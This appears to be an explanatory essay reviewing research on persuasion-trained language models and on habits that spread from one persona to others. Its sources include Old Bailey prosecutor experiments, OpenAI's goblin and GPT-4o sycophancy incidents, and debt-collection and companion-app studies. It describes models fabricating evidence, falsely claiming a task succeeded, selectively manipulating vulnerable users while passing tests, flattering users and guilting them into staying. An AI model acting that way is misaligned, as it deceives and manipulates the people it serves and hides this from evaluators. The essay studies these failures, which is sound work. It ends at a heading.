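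The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people. Thirty-eight paid participants compared pitches from Llama before and after training with text feedback, and they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent), almost exactly the simulated result. Because each participant judged many pitches, this is weaker evidence than 925 independent votes would be. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) also reports an experiment with people, in which a misaligned model changed attitudes by about a third of a standard deviation more after supervised training on persuasive text. Further training on preferences added nothing.

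A firm could easily copy El and Zou's method. One training run took an hour or two on a single chip. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's service rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales data.

El and Zou call their result emergent misalignment, but they tested each model only on the task it was trained for. The sales models, for example, were trained to pitch electronics and then tested on pitching other electronics. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether the harm they measured spreads to other tasks.

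### A prosecutor that invents evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect with reinforcement learning, and they did test the models on other jobs. They used 1,221 criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. The prosecutor, a small Qwen model, gets a numbered list of evidence that the judge can't see and argues for conviction over three rounds. After each round, the judge, a larger Qwen model, estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty. Because the list of evidence is fixed, anything the prosecutor makes up is fairly easy to spot.

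The reward depends almost entirely on how far the judge's estimate moves:

reward = final belief in guilt − initial belief in guilt + a small bonus for correct formatting

A neutral judge starts with a 0.50 probability of guilt and a stubborn one with 0.10. With the stubborn judge, 100 training steps raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for an 8-billion-parameter model. After training, the judge therefore usually ended up nearly certain of guilt.

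Over the same period, the prosecutor's fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Wei and colleagues also tracked 11 kinds of misaligned strategy, including giving false information, distorting real evidence and dictating what the judge should believe. The number of different kinds used per game rose by more than 25 percent. The prompt had told the model to be honest about what it presented.

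In one case, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from the pub, neither of which was in the evidence. The Old Bailey records end in 1913, long before pubs had surveillance cameras.

The judge was unusually easy to fool, though, because its prompt said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Debtors often can't check what a collector tells them, so the game may be closer to debt collection than to ordinary selling.

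Debt collection also resembles the stubborn version of the game, because collectors mostly talk to people who start out unable or unwilling to pay. The model fabricated in 73 percent of games after training against the neutral judge, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

The KnownLieBench researchers found no clear effect from rewarding the company's preferred outcome, perhaps because their model seldom reached it. In contrast, every courtroom game earns a graded reward.

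Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 courtroom games, adjusting for the strength of each case, the model and the type of prompt. False information, misrepresentation and coercion were among the strategies most closely associated with convincing the judge, but logical argument was also associated with success. The reward was the same whether the model won honestly or through deception or coercion, so training could reinforce whichever effective tactic the model found first.

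### From the courtroom to a house viewing

Wei and colleagues then tested the trained prosecutors in two other games. In one, a seller who knows the truth about a house's features, such as its garage and basement, tries to get a buyer to view it. In the other, a nutritionist works from a list of true and false claims to persuade a patient to improve their energy levels. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced both games and used reinforcement learning for the opposite purpose, to make models less deceptive.

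Both sizes of model made substantially more false claims in these jobs after the courtroom training than before it, and the larger model's count more than doubled. The effect spread from one persuasive task to others, which makes this the most relevant result so far for a firm that wants to reuse a model. A lender that trains a model to collect debts and then uses it to sell payment insurance could see the same effect.

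The nutrition result is less certain because its 28 games all draw on the same five facts. Both new jobs still involve persuading someone, so they don't show how the trained prosecutor would respond to a request for help.

### Losing track of the evidence

A prosecutor that cites a nonexistent video might be lying, or it might not have noticed that the video isn't on the list. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the versions from all three stages whether each claim was true.

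They asked the model about each claim in two ways. For the direct question, the model got the case background and the evidence but no role. For the in-role question, it saw the trial up to just before it made the claim, when the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer for the record. One claim, from a murder trial that followed a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, was that nobody had reported a phantom on the night of the killing.

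Fabrications apparently became cruder over training, since later ones were easier to recognize as false. But when the researchers had each version of the model judge the same claims, later versions rated more of them true. The models also made more mistakes while playing their role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications aren't deliberate, because the model doesn't recognize them as false.

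That is plausible, but there are other explanations. The test contained only false claims, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" to anything would produce the same pattern. A model might also say "true" while playing its role to protect its case, which would be another lie rather than a mistake, but that doesn't explain its answers to the direct question, where it had no case to protect.

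The direct question is also the only part of the study that doesn't give the model a persuasive role. The decline there is a hint that persuasion training can affect answers to ordinary factual questions asked with no role prompt, although these questions were still about Old Bailey trials. If sales training has a similar effect, a firm shouldn't use its sales model to summarize or review the model's own calls, because it might record a discount it invented as one the company offers.

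### Making honesty pay

The reward itself explains much of the problem. Suppose that a clean argument moves the stubborn judge from 0.10 to 0.50, while an argument with three kinds of misaligned strategy moves the judge to 0.86. (These beliefs are invented for illustration.) Without the formatting bonus, the rewards are:

- clean argument: 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40
- dishonest argument: 0.86 − 0.10 = 0.76

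Training will favor the dishonest argument. Wei and colleagues' most effective remedy subtracts 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that another model finds in the game:

- clean argument: 0.40 − 0 = 0.40
- dishonest argument: 0.76 − (3 × 0.3) = −0.14

The clean argument now scores higher. But if the model could reach 0.86 before the penalty with just one kind of misaligned strategy, it would score 0.46 after it, which is still higher than the clean argument. The penalty also counts kinds of strategy, not individual lies, so a model that has invented one exhibit can invent five more without increasing the penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty worked better against coercion than against false or distorted claims.

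Wei and colleagues also tried simpler remedies. One was a prompt that defined 31 permitted strategies and the 11 forbidden ones. Another was to train the model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate 614 games that contained no misaligned strategies. These games were written by either the model itself or the stronger GPT-5.4-mini.

| Remedy | Change in misaligned strategies, 4B model | 8B model |
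|---|---|---|
| Prompt, before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Prompt and the model's own clean games, before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Prompt and penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

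The improvements in the first three rows didn't last. The models quickly returned to misaligned strategies once the researchers rewarded them only for changing the judge's mind, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better aligned. In some games, the model correctly identified in its written reasoning what was forbidden, then did it anyway in its argument. A sales firm that relies on a compliance paragraph in the prompt, or on a set of example sales calls, should expect the same if it later rewards the model only for closed sales.

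The penalty had a more durable effect but made the models less persuasive. With the prompt and the penalty, the shift in the judge's belief improved by 27.3 percent for the smaller model and 26.0 percent for the larger one, compared with about 76 and 132 percent without a penalty. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's clean games raised the gains to 31.0 and 48.5 percent. In these tests, the small models then balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

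This illustrates the bargain in El and Zou's title more clearly than most of their own sales results do, because a firm that adds the penalty gives up persuasive power that a less scrupulous competitor keeps.

Extra training in judging evidence as true or false made the models nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The penalty improved their behavior without making them much better at spotting fabrications. A firm therefore can't show that its sales model is honest by showing that the model can tell true evidence from false.

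The same Qwen judge imposed the penalties during training and counted violations in the final tests, so the prosecutors could have learned to lie in ways it misses. This is less of a worry because human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of its verdicts on 30 games, including some played by models trained with the penalty.

The models trained with the penalty also used fewer misaligned strategies when selling houses and giving nutrition advice. This supports the earlier finding of spillover. If reinforcement learning made models less honest regardless of the reward, these models should have become less honest too.

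### Rewarding a model for happy customers

Some firms may prefer to reward good ratings instead of sales, but this can also teach a model to deceive. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say it had booked the ticket. When a second model filtered such lies out of the training data, the first model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

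In a therapy setting, the researchers set up the experiment so that only 2 percent of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged habits such as drug use only in them. Its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity changed almost not at all. Mixing safety examples into the training improved those scores but left most of the harmful behavior in place.

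Williams and colleagues also report that the habits carried over between scenarios of the same type, and often to different types of conversation. Even when habits spread this way, the model can avoid the poor test scores one might expect. A collections model rewarded for payments could likewise learn which debtors give in to pressure and apply it only to them, so a tester playing a confident, well-informed debtor would not see it.

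In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a model for dishonesty in tasks unrelated to its training. They simulated conversations between an AI therapist and either benign users, who wanted sound help, or biased users, who wanted approval for harmful plans, such as a recovering alcoholic's plan to start drinking again. The simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the best-rated ones.

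They then used DeceptionBench, a test that looks for answers that contradict what the model believes or has just reasoned. With supervised fine-tuning, the results were:

| Share of biased users | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the increase at 10 percent. But their figures suggest a test of about 180 questions, so that increase is about five answers, and part of it disappears at 20 percent. The increase at 50 percent and above is more convincing. The study also has a useful control that many others lack, the model in the first row, which went through the same training with only benign users.

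Hu and colleagues also mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary training data and tested the models with MASK, a benchmark that first establishes a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. In one question, the model has to reassure customers about a product under investigation for harmful substances. With 1 percent bad data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25 percent lower than before this training and more than 30 percent lower than the score of a copy trained on clean data. Llama's score fell by only 8 percent.

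The results on DeceptionBench were less consistent. Qwen gave deceptive answers 18.9 percent of the time after training on clean data and 22.8 percent of the time when 2 percent of the data was bad, but its rate was already 21.7 percent before this training. Llama was less deceptive with 5 percent bad data than with none. Its rate rose clearly at 30 percent bad data, then fell back at 50 percent.

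A small amount of bad data can make some models dishonest in unrelated situations, but 1 percent isn't a reliable threshold. The models' scores on general knowledge, math and coding stayed about the same, so ordinary quality checks wouldn't reveal the problem. If a firm trains a model on recorded sales calls, more than 1 percent of the answers in its data may well be misleading.

These effects appeared on tasks far from the training, but the training wasn't commercial. In the MASK example, dishonesty spread from medical advice to selling, whereas a firm with a sales model needs to know whether it spreads from selling to other tasks.

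### The closest test so far

Nobody seems to have published a study that trains a model to sell or collect debts and then tests it on unrelated tasks. Developers of sales models have concentrated on how the models behave during sales calls. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a telemarketing model. They name invented facts as a weakness of existing models, and their evaluation focuses on sales skills. *IB-RL* (2026) describes an audit of car telesales calls, in which a model looks for false claims about the vehicle. The model is instructed not to mistake "normal sales pushes" for deception, and to flag only clear cases even if that means missing some.

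An experiment by Chang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a model trained to sell behaves differently elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 persuasive arguments about harmless subjects, after removing all the deliberately deceptive ones. They then had a simulated user express disbelief in a claim, without prompting the model to persuade anyone.

After training, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 59 percent of these conversations, up from 23 percent before. The rate rose from 59 to 72 percent for harmless opinions, such as whether fresh juice tastes better than bottled, and from 25 to 33 percent for claims about freeing AI from human control. The model also began to defend a few plainly harmful claims, which it had never done before training. When a user said that kidnapping and torture were wrong, it replied that such extreme measures might sometimes be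 necessary to protect others.

The training data contained no lies or harmful subjects, so the effect differs from the usual pattern, in which bad examples produce bad behavior. The effect also seems to require training, because when Chang and colleagues pushed the original model's activations toward persuasion instead of training it, its rate of unprompted arguing didn't reliably increase.

This counts as spillover to conversations where the model has no persuasive role, but the evidence is thin. The researchers tested one small model and compared it only with the untrained version, so some of the change could have come from training of any kind. The training examples paired a claim with an argument, and every test conversation began with a user's view of a claim. The model may have learned to argue whenever a user brings up a claim, which is different from becoming pushy with someone who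 wants help with a budget. However, a sales model learns from very similar exchanges, in which a customer expresses a doubt and the seller argues against it.

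## What OpenAI found when rewarded habits spread through ChatGPT

No published study follows a sales model outside sales, but OpenAI has described how a ChatGPT personality accidentally affected the model's behavior elsewhere. ChatGPT used to offer an optional personality called "Nerdy", which made the model more likely to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the word began appearing in responses to people who had never chosen that personality. OpenAI had rewarded the model for playing Nerdy, much as a firm might reward a model for playing a sales persona, though Nerdy wasn't one.

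### One personality's reward

ChatGPT's Nerdy personality had its own system prompt, which described the model as an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human". During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also rewarded replies that suited the personality, and in doing so unintentionally rewarded mentions of goblins.

The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't seem alarming at the time. A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, so staff looked at which conversations the words came from. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5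 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions.

Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses shows how concentrated the habit was:

- with Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- without Nerdy: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. A third of all mentions still came from conversations without Nerdy, because there were far more of those conversations.

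To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the answers with either word higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets.

This explains the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not those elsewhere, where the reward didn't apply. So OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

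OpenAI gives no absolute rates, and the same relative growth can mean very different increases in how often "goblin" appears. Suppose the word starts out in 1 percent of Nerdy answers and, given the 78-fold gap, 0.013 percent of other answers. If both rates triple, the Nerdy rate rises by two percentage points and the other rate by less than 0.03.

The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the wider increase is good but not conclusive. OpenAI doesn't report a comparison run without that reward, and another reward that slightly favored creatures everywhere could also have raised both rates together. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy training.

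### How goblins got into the next model

OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit along:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers happen to contain a goblin.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and mentions goblins even more readily.

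The first three steps are ordinary reinforcement learning. The fourth matters most for spillover because developers can reuse a saved answer without the Nerdy prompt that produced it. If they put it in a general dataset this way, the model learns to imitate it, including the goblin reference, as ordinary assistant behavior.

OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

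OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even when Nerdy conversations were excluded. Its training had started before anyone found the cause. The reused examples are an obvious explanation, but OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 with the faulty reward. It doesn't say whether it did, so it's hard to tell how much the examples contributed.

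For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out data containing creature words. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to rely on an instruction instead. Willison (2026) reproduces the text, which forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction was in a file OpenAI had posted publicly. OpenAI also published a command for removing the instruction, for users who wanted the goblin references back.

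Filtering the data may not be enough to keep a habit out of the next model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with them. Misalignment can also pass between models through data that looks harmless. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release about the version published in *Nature*, a trait can persist even after researchers remove it from the data.

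The effect in *Subliminal Learning* occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model, which is likely when a firm fine-tunes one model for several jobs. Using a different base model doesn't fully prevent traits from spreading, since Hunter and colleagues saw them sometimes pass between different models through ordinary text.

The word "goblin" appeared in the training data, so the habit could spread without any hidden signal. But if a lender reuses its collection calls to train a new model, that model might pick up some of the old one's manner even if every false threat is deleted from the transcripts.

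### Should so distinctive a prompt have leaked?

According to the Persona Hierarchy Model, behavior learned under a prompt far from the default persona mostly stays with that prompt. This seems to predict that goblin mentions would stay with Nerdy. Zhao and colleagues tested nearly this case by training a small model to mention goblins under the first sentence of the Nerdy prompt. They measured a narrowness of 61.9 percentage points, so the habit stayed almost entirely with that prompt. Across three training prompts, the average rate was 63.8 percent under the training prompt and 0.4 percent under others.

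Much of the apparent conflict between this result and what happened at OpenAI comes from the units. In the small models, goblins were roughly 160 times as common under the training prompt as elsewhere, compared with about 78 times in ChatGPT. A rise from nearly nothing to 0.4 percent hardly affects narrowness, but it is a large relative increase and would mean a great many goblins in a product with hundreds of millions of users. By the theory's standard, the habit may have stayed fairly well confined to OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and still spread enough for people to notice.

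Reused training data could explain the rest. Zhao and colleagues taught a model the goblin habit first with no system prompt and then again under a role prompt. The rate under other prompts was 46.4 percent after the first round and 68.0 percent after the second, whereas role training without the first round had added almost nothing outside its own prompt. Goblins in ChatGPT's general fine-tuning data might have acted like the first round and made later Nerdy training spread further. This is speculative because the experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, while OpenAI's habit began with reinforcement learning.

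The same nerdy sentence contained other habits less well. The last column below shows what happened when the researchers first trained the model to respond to that sentence as it would with no system prompt:

| Habit taught under the nerdy sentence | Narrowness, in points | Narrowness after that training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Sycophancy | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Reward hacking | 18.5 | −0.1 |

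Some of the difference between the goblin and sycophancy results may be because an untrained model already agrees with some wrong answers but almost never mentions goblins. Still, mentioning goblins seems to be an unusually easy habit to contain, and it spread beyond the Nerdy personality anyway. Flattering a customer or gaming a sales target looks more like the other two habits.

### If the habit had been a sales habit

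The goblin case is the most direct evidence so far that a reward for one product persona can change a widely used model outside that persona. The word involved was harmless, though, and easy to count with a text search. Even so, it took months after the first count to find the cause.

A sales habit would be much harder to count. A search for "Only two left in stock" would find true, useful statements along with false, manipulative ones, and a word search would miss a cancellation fee that the model left out. The developer would need people or another model to judge a large sample of conversations, including many unrelated to shopping.

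The harm from a spreading habit also depends on how common the habit was to begin with. Suppose a developer adds a shopping persona to its general assistant, and rewarding that persona for sales makes a habit 50 percent more common everywhere. If the habit appeared in one response in 10,000, this adds one case per 20,000 responses outside the shopping persona. If the habit is agreeing with mistaken users, and the model already did so in 10 percent of the relevant conversations, this adds one case per 20 of those conversations. The same relative growth was nearly harmless for goblins mainly because they were so rare at the start.

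Filtering by keyword wouldn't work here, but Zhao and colleagues propose a method that needs no list of forbidden words. It penalizes a model for changing how it responds without a system prompt. They tested it on a habit of mentioning goblins, learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent in one model and from 50.5 to 6.1 percent in the other. The test prompts included OpenAI's own instruction against mentioning creatures. It is unknown whether the penalty would also confine sales pressure.

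### When the reward covers the whole product

A year before the goblin report, OpenAI had a more serious problem with a reward that wasn't tied to any persona. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes an attempt to improve the model's default personality that relied too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed within days, explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

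A simplified example shows how that can happen. Say the model's reward is a weighted average of a main score and a user-approval score. An honest reply gets 0.8 on the main score and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Weight on approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Neither reply has changed, but training now favors flattery. OpenAI published no weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

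A thumbs-up has some commercial value, even though it isn't a sale, because satisfied users tend to come back. The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. It also reports that ChatGPT was validating users' delusions by March 2025, so the April update can't be the only cause of such behavior.

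OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release, but none of the tests caught its sycophancy. The automated tests of behavior generally gave good results, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, whereas this model was harming ordinary users by pleasing them. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model, but the trial drew in part on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured what training had rewarded.

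Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It changed the system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about a day. The goblin habit was harder to undo because it was already in the training data for the next model.

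After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, which later included Nerdy.

The GPT-4o flattery wasn't spillover, because OpenAI had rewarded approval across the whole product where it appeared. It is closer to a sales bot becoming pushier with shoppers after training on sales. The case is better evidence of harm than the goblin case, but it doesn't show whether a habit rewarded in one persona can spread beyond it.

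If a shopping persona learned from customers' ratings, the reward would apply to one persona, as it did with Nerdy, but it would encourage flattery, which spread almost completely between topics in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments. Higher ratings from shoppers couldn't rule out this kind of spread, so the developer would have to remove the shopping prompt and check whether the model had become more willing to agree with people who are wrong about their health, money or plans.

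## Sales and collections bots with real people

In most experiments so far, language models also played the shoppers and debtors. Experiments with real people show how much a commercial persona can change what customers do, and reports on deployed bots show some of what goes wrong outside a laboratory. Nearly all of this evidence is about in-role behavior, because people usually meet such a bot while it is selling or collecting.

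### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. The participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers' software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the participants, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

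Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others chatted with one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favored any books, and which ones. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

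| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

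Chatting with a model instead of searching made little difference by itself. The instruction to persuade added 34 points, and the five models didn't differ significantly in how well they followed it. Without that instruction, the models described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same language. So acting as a shop's assistant wasn't enough to make them biased, and a deployer could presumably remove the bias by deleting the instruction.

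The labels had no statistically significant effect, but given the margins of error, they may have reduced the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by up to about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, with newly recruited participants. Even with a 12-point drop, nearly half of participants would have chosen a sponsored book after an explicit warning.

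The models almost always praised sponsored books, but how they treated the other books better predicted what people chose. They often added caveats to the unsponsored books or described them briefly and flatly. People chose sponsored books more often when the models did more of this, but this is only a correlation because the models picked their own tactics. The models rarely fabricated claims, so most of the steering would pass a test like KnownLieBench, which looks for false statements.

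Participants could also swap their book for one dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion created real conviction. I read less into it, partly because most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40.

After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, roughly one in seven of the people in the persuasion groups who had wanted to keep theirs no longer did, a drop of about 5 percentage points. People spending their own money on something important may be harder to steer.

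### Asking for a donation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers, or had a chat about an unrelated subject. The fundraisers' firm had collected for the charity for seven years. The researchers prompted Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

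Compared with the unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

The AI's advantage may depend on writing longer messages faster than people do. In a related experiment on political opinions, the AI beat elite debaters, but the gap vanished when it had to match the length and speed of their messages. A bot on the telephone can't deliver 300 words in a second, so these results apply more to sales chats than to collection calls.

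### Four days with an automated debt collector

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender's telephone calls about debts that fell overdue in 2021 and 2022. The lender's AI caller had a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognize as a machine's. It sorted their replies into seven categories, such as agreeing to pay, asking for more time or being unable to pay. It typically answered from a script, so it was closer to an elaborate phone menu than to ChatGPT.

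The lender ran a randomized experiment on borrowers who were late for the second time and had more than 300 yuan (about $42) left to repay. Each month it picked 10 percent of these cases at random. Human callers handled half of them from the second day after the due date (day 2). The AI handled the other half from day 2 to day 5, and human callers took over on day 6.

Choi and colleagues measured the money collected as a share of the overdue amount, discounted for delay. By day 5, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less than the human callers. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, and it was still 0.7 points after a year.

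Choi and colleagues also used smaller debts to study the effect of leaving the AI in charge for longer. The lender gave almost all debts of 300 yuan or less to the AI permanently, while people took over larger debts by day 6. Borrowers just below and just above 300 yuan were otherwise similar, so the researchers could attribute a jump in repayment at that limit to the type of caller. Repayment was 9 points lower with the AI after a month and 5 points lower after a year.

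The share of borrowers who promised to pay on the first call they answered was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human caller. Borrowers who did promise were also less likely to pay that day if they had made the promise to the AI.

Human callers did better partly because they applied more pressure. They called borrowers more often than the AI did. Before April 2022, they also called borrowers' "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues, much more often than the AI did by the fourth day. When the lender banned both humans and the AI from making such calls in the first days, the AI's shortfall through day 4 fell from 13.3 to 9.4 points.

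The AI calls seem to have affected later payments too. Borrowers who had first dealt with the AI were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next monthly payment, and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Borrowers whose first human call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced employee also repaid less at first, but they soon caught up with the others. Choi and colleagues call this comparison suggestive, because even those callers were much more effective than the AI.

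This is a change in the borrowers' behavior outside the call, not in the model's, so it isn't spillover in the sense used here. But it means a collections bot can harm a lender's other business even if the bot's own behavior doesn't change.

AI did better in other field experiments. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomized experiments at a loan-collection firm that didn't tell borrowers they were talking to an AI.

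*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports that an AI debt collector outperformed human collectors by 49 to 94 percent when its instructions suited the borrower, which meant showing positive emotions to people who were slightly late and negative ones to those who were repeatedly late. When the instructions were unsuitable, the AI did worse than the human collectors because it followed them anyway.

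Disclosure may explain some of the difference between these results and the Chinese lender's. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an AI caller sold loan renewals as well as proficient employees did, but saying at the start of the call that it was an AI cut its success rate by 80 percent. In the Javo trial, however, the bot identified itself as an AI and did about as well as the sites' own staff. Tannenbaum reports that 11.26 percent of the visitors who chatted with the bot bought, booked or became a lead, compared with 11.20 percent for staff.

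### When leaving is bad for business

A company can also profit from a bot's persistence when the bot isn't directly selling anything. Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

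The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion app and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of them read the replies and looked for six tactics, including guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and ignoring the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
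| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 percent. The paper's abstract gives this as the rate for all 1,200 farewells, but the rate is 31 percent when Flourish is included.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time. The contrast fits the idea that commercial incentives shape how a companion behaves, but one app is weak evidence. The audit also can't show what caused the behavior. A developer might have rewarded long sessions in training or prompted the model to be clingy. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so a possessive goodbye might come from a character's description. A model could also have learned it from romantic fiction.

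De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and said goodbye, and the bot gave a scripted reply. People who got a polite goodbye sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds.

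Curiosity seems to explain why that line worked. The needier and more forceful lines also kept people writing, partly out of anger. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative line, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, but a firm that counted only messages would have recorded all of these replies as success.

A subscription service could easily create the same incentive by rewarding a bot for every customer who doesn't cancel. These experiments don't show whether a model trained that way would also try to prolong a conversation about something else.

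### Eve and the $266 debt

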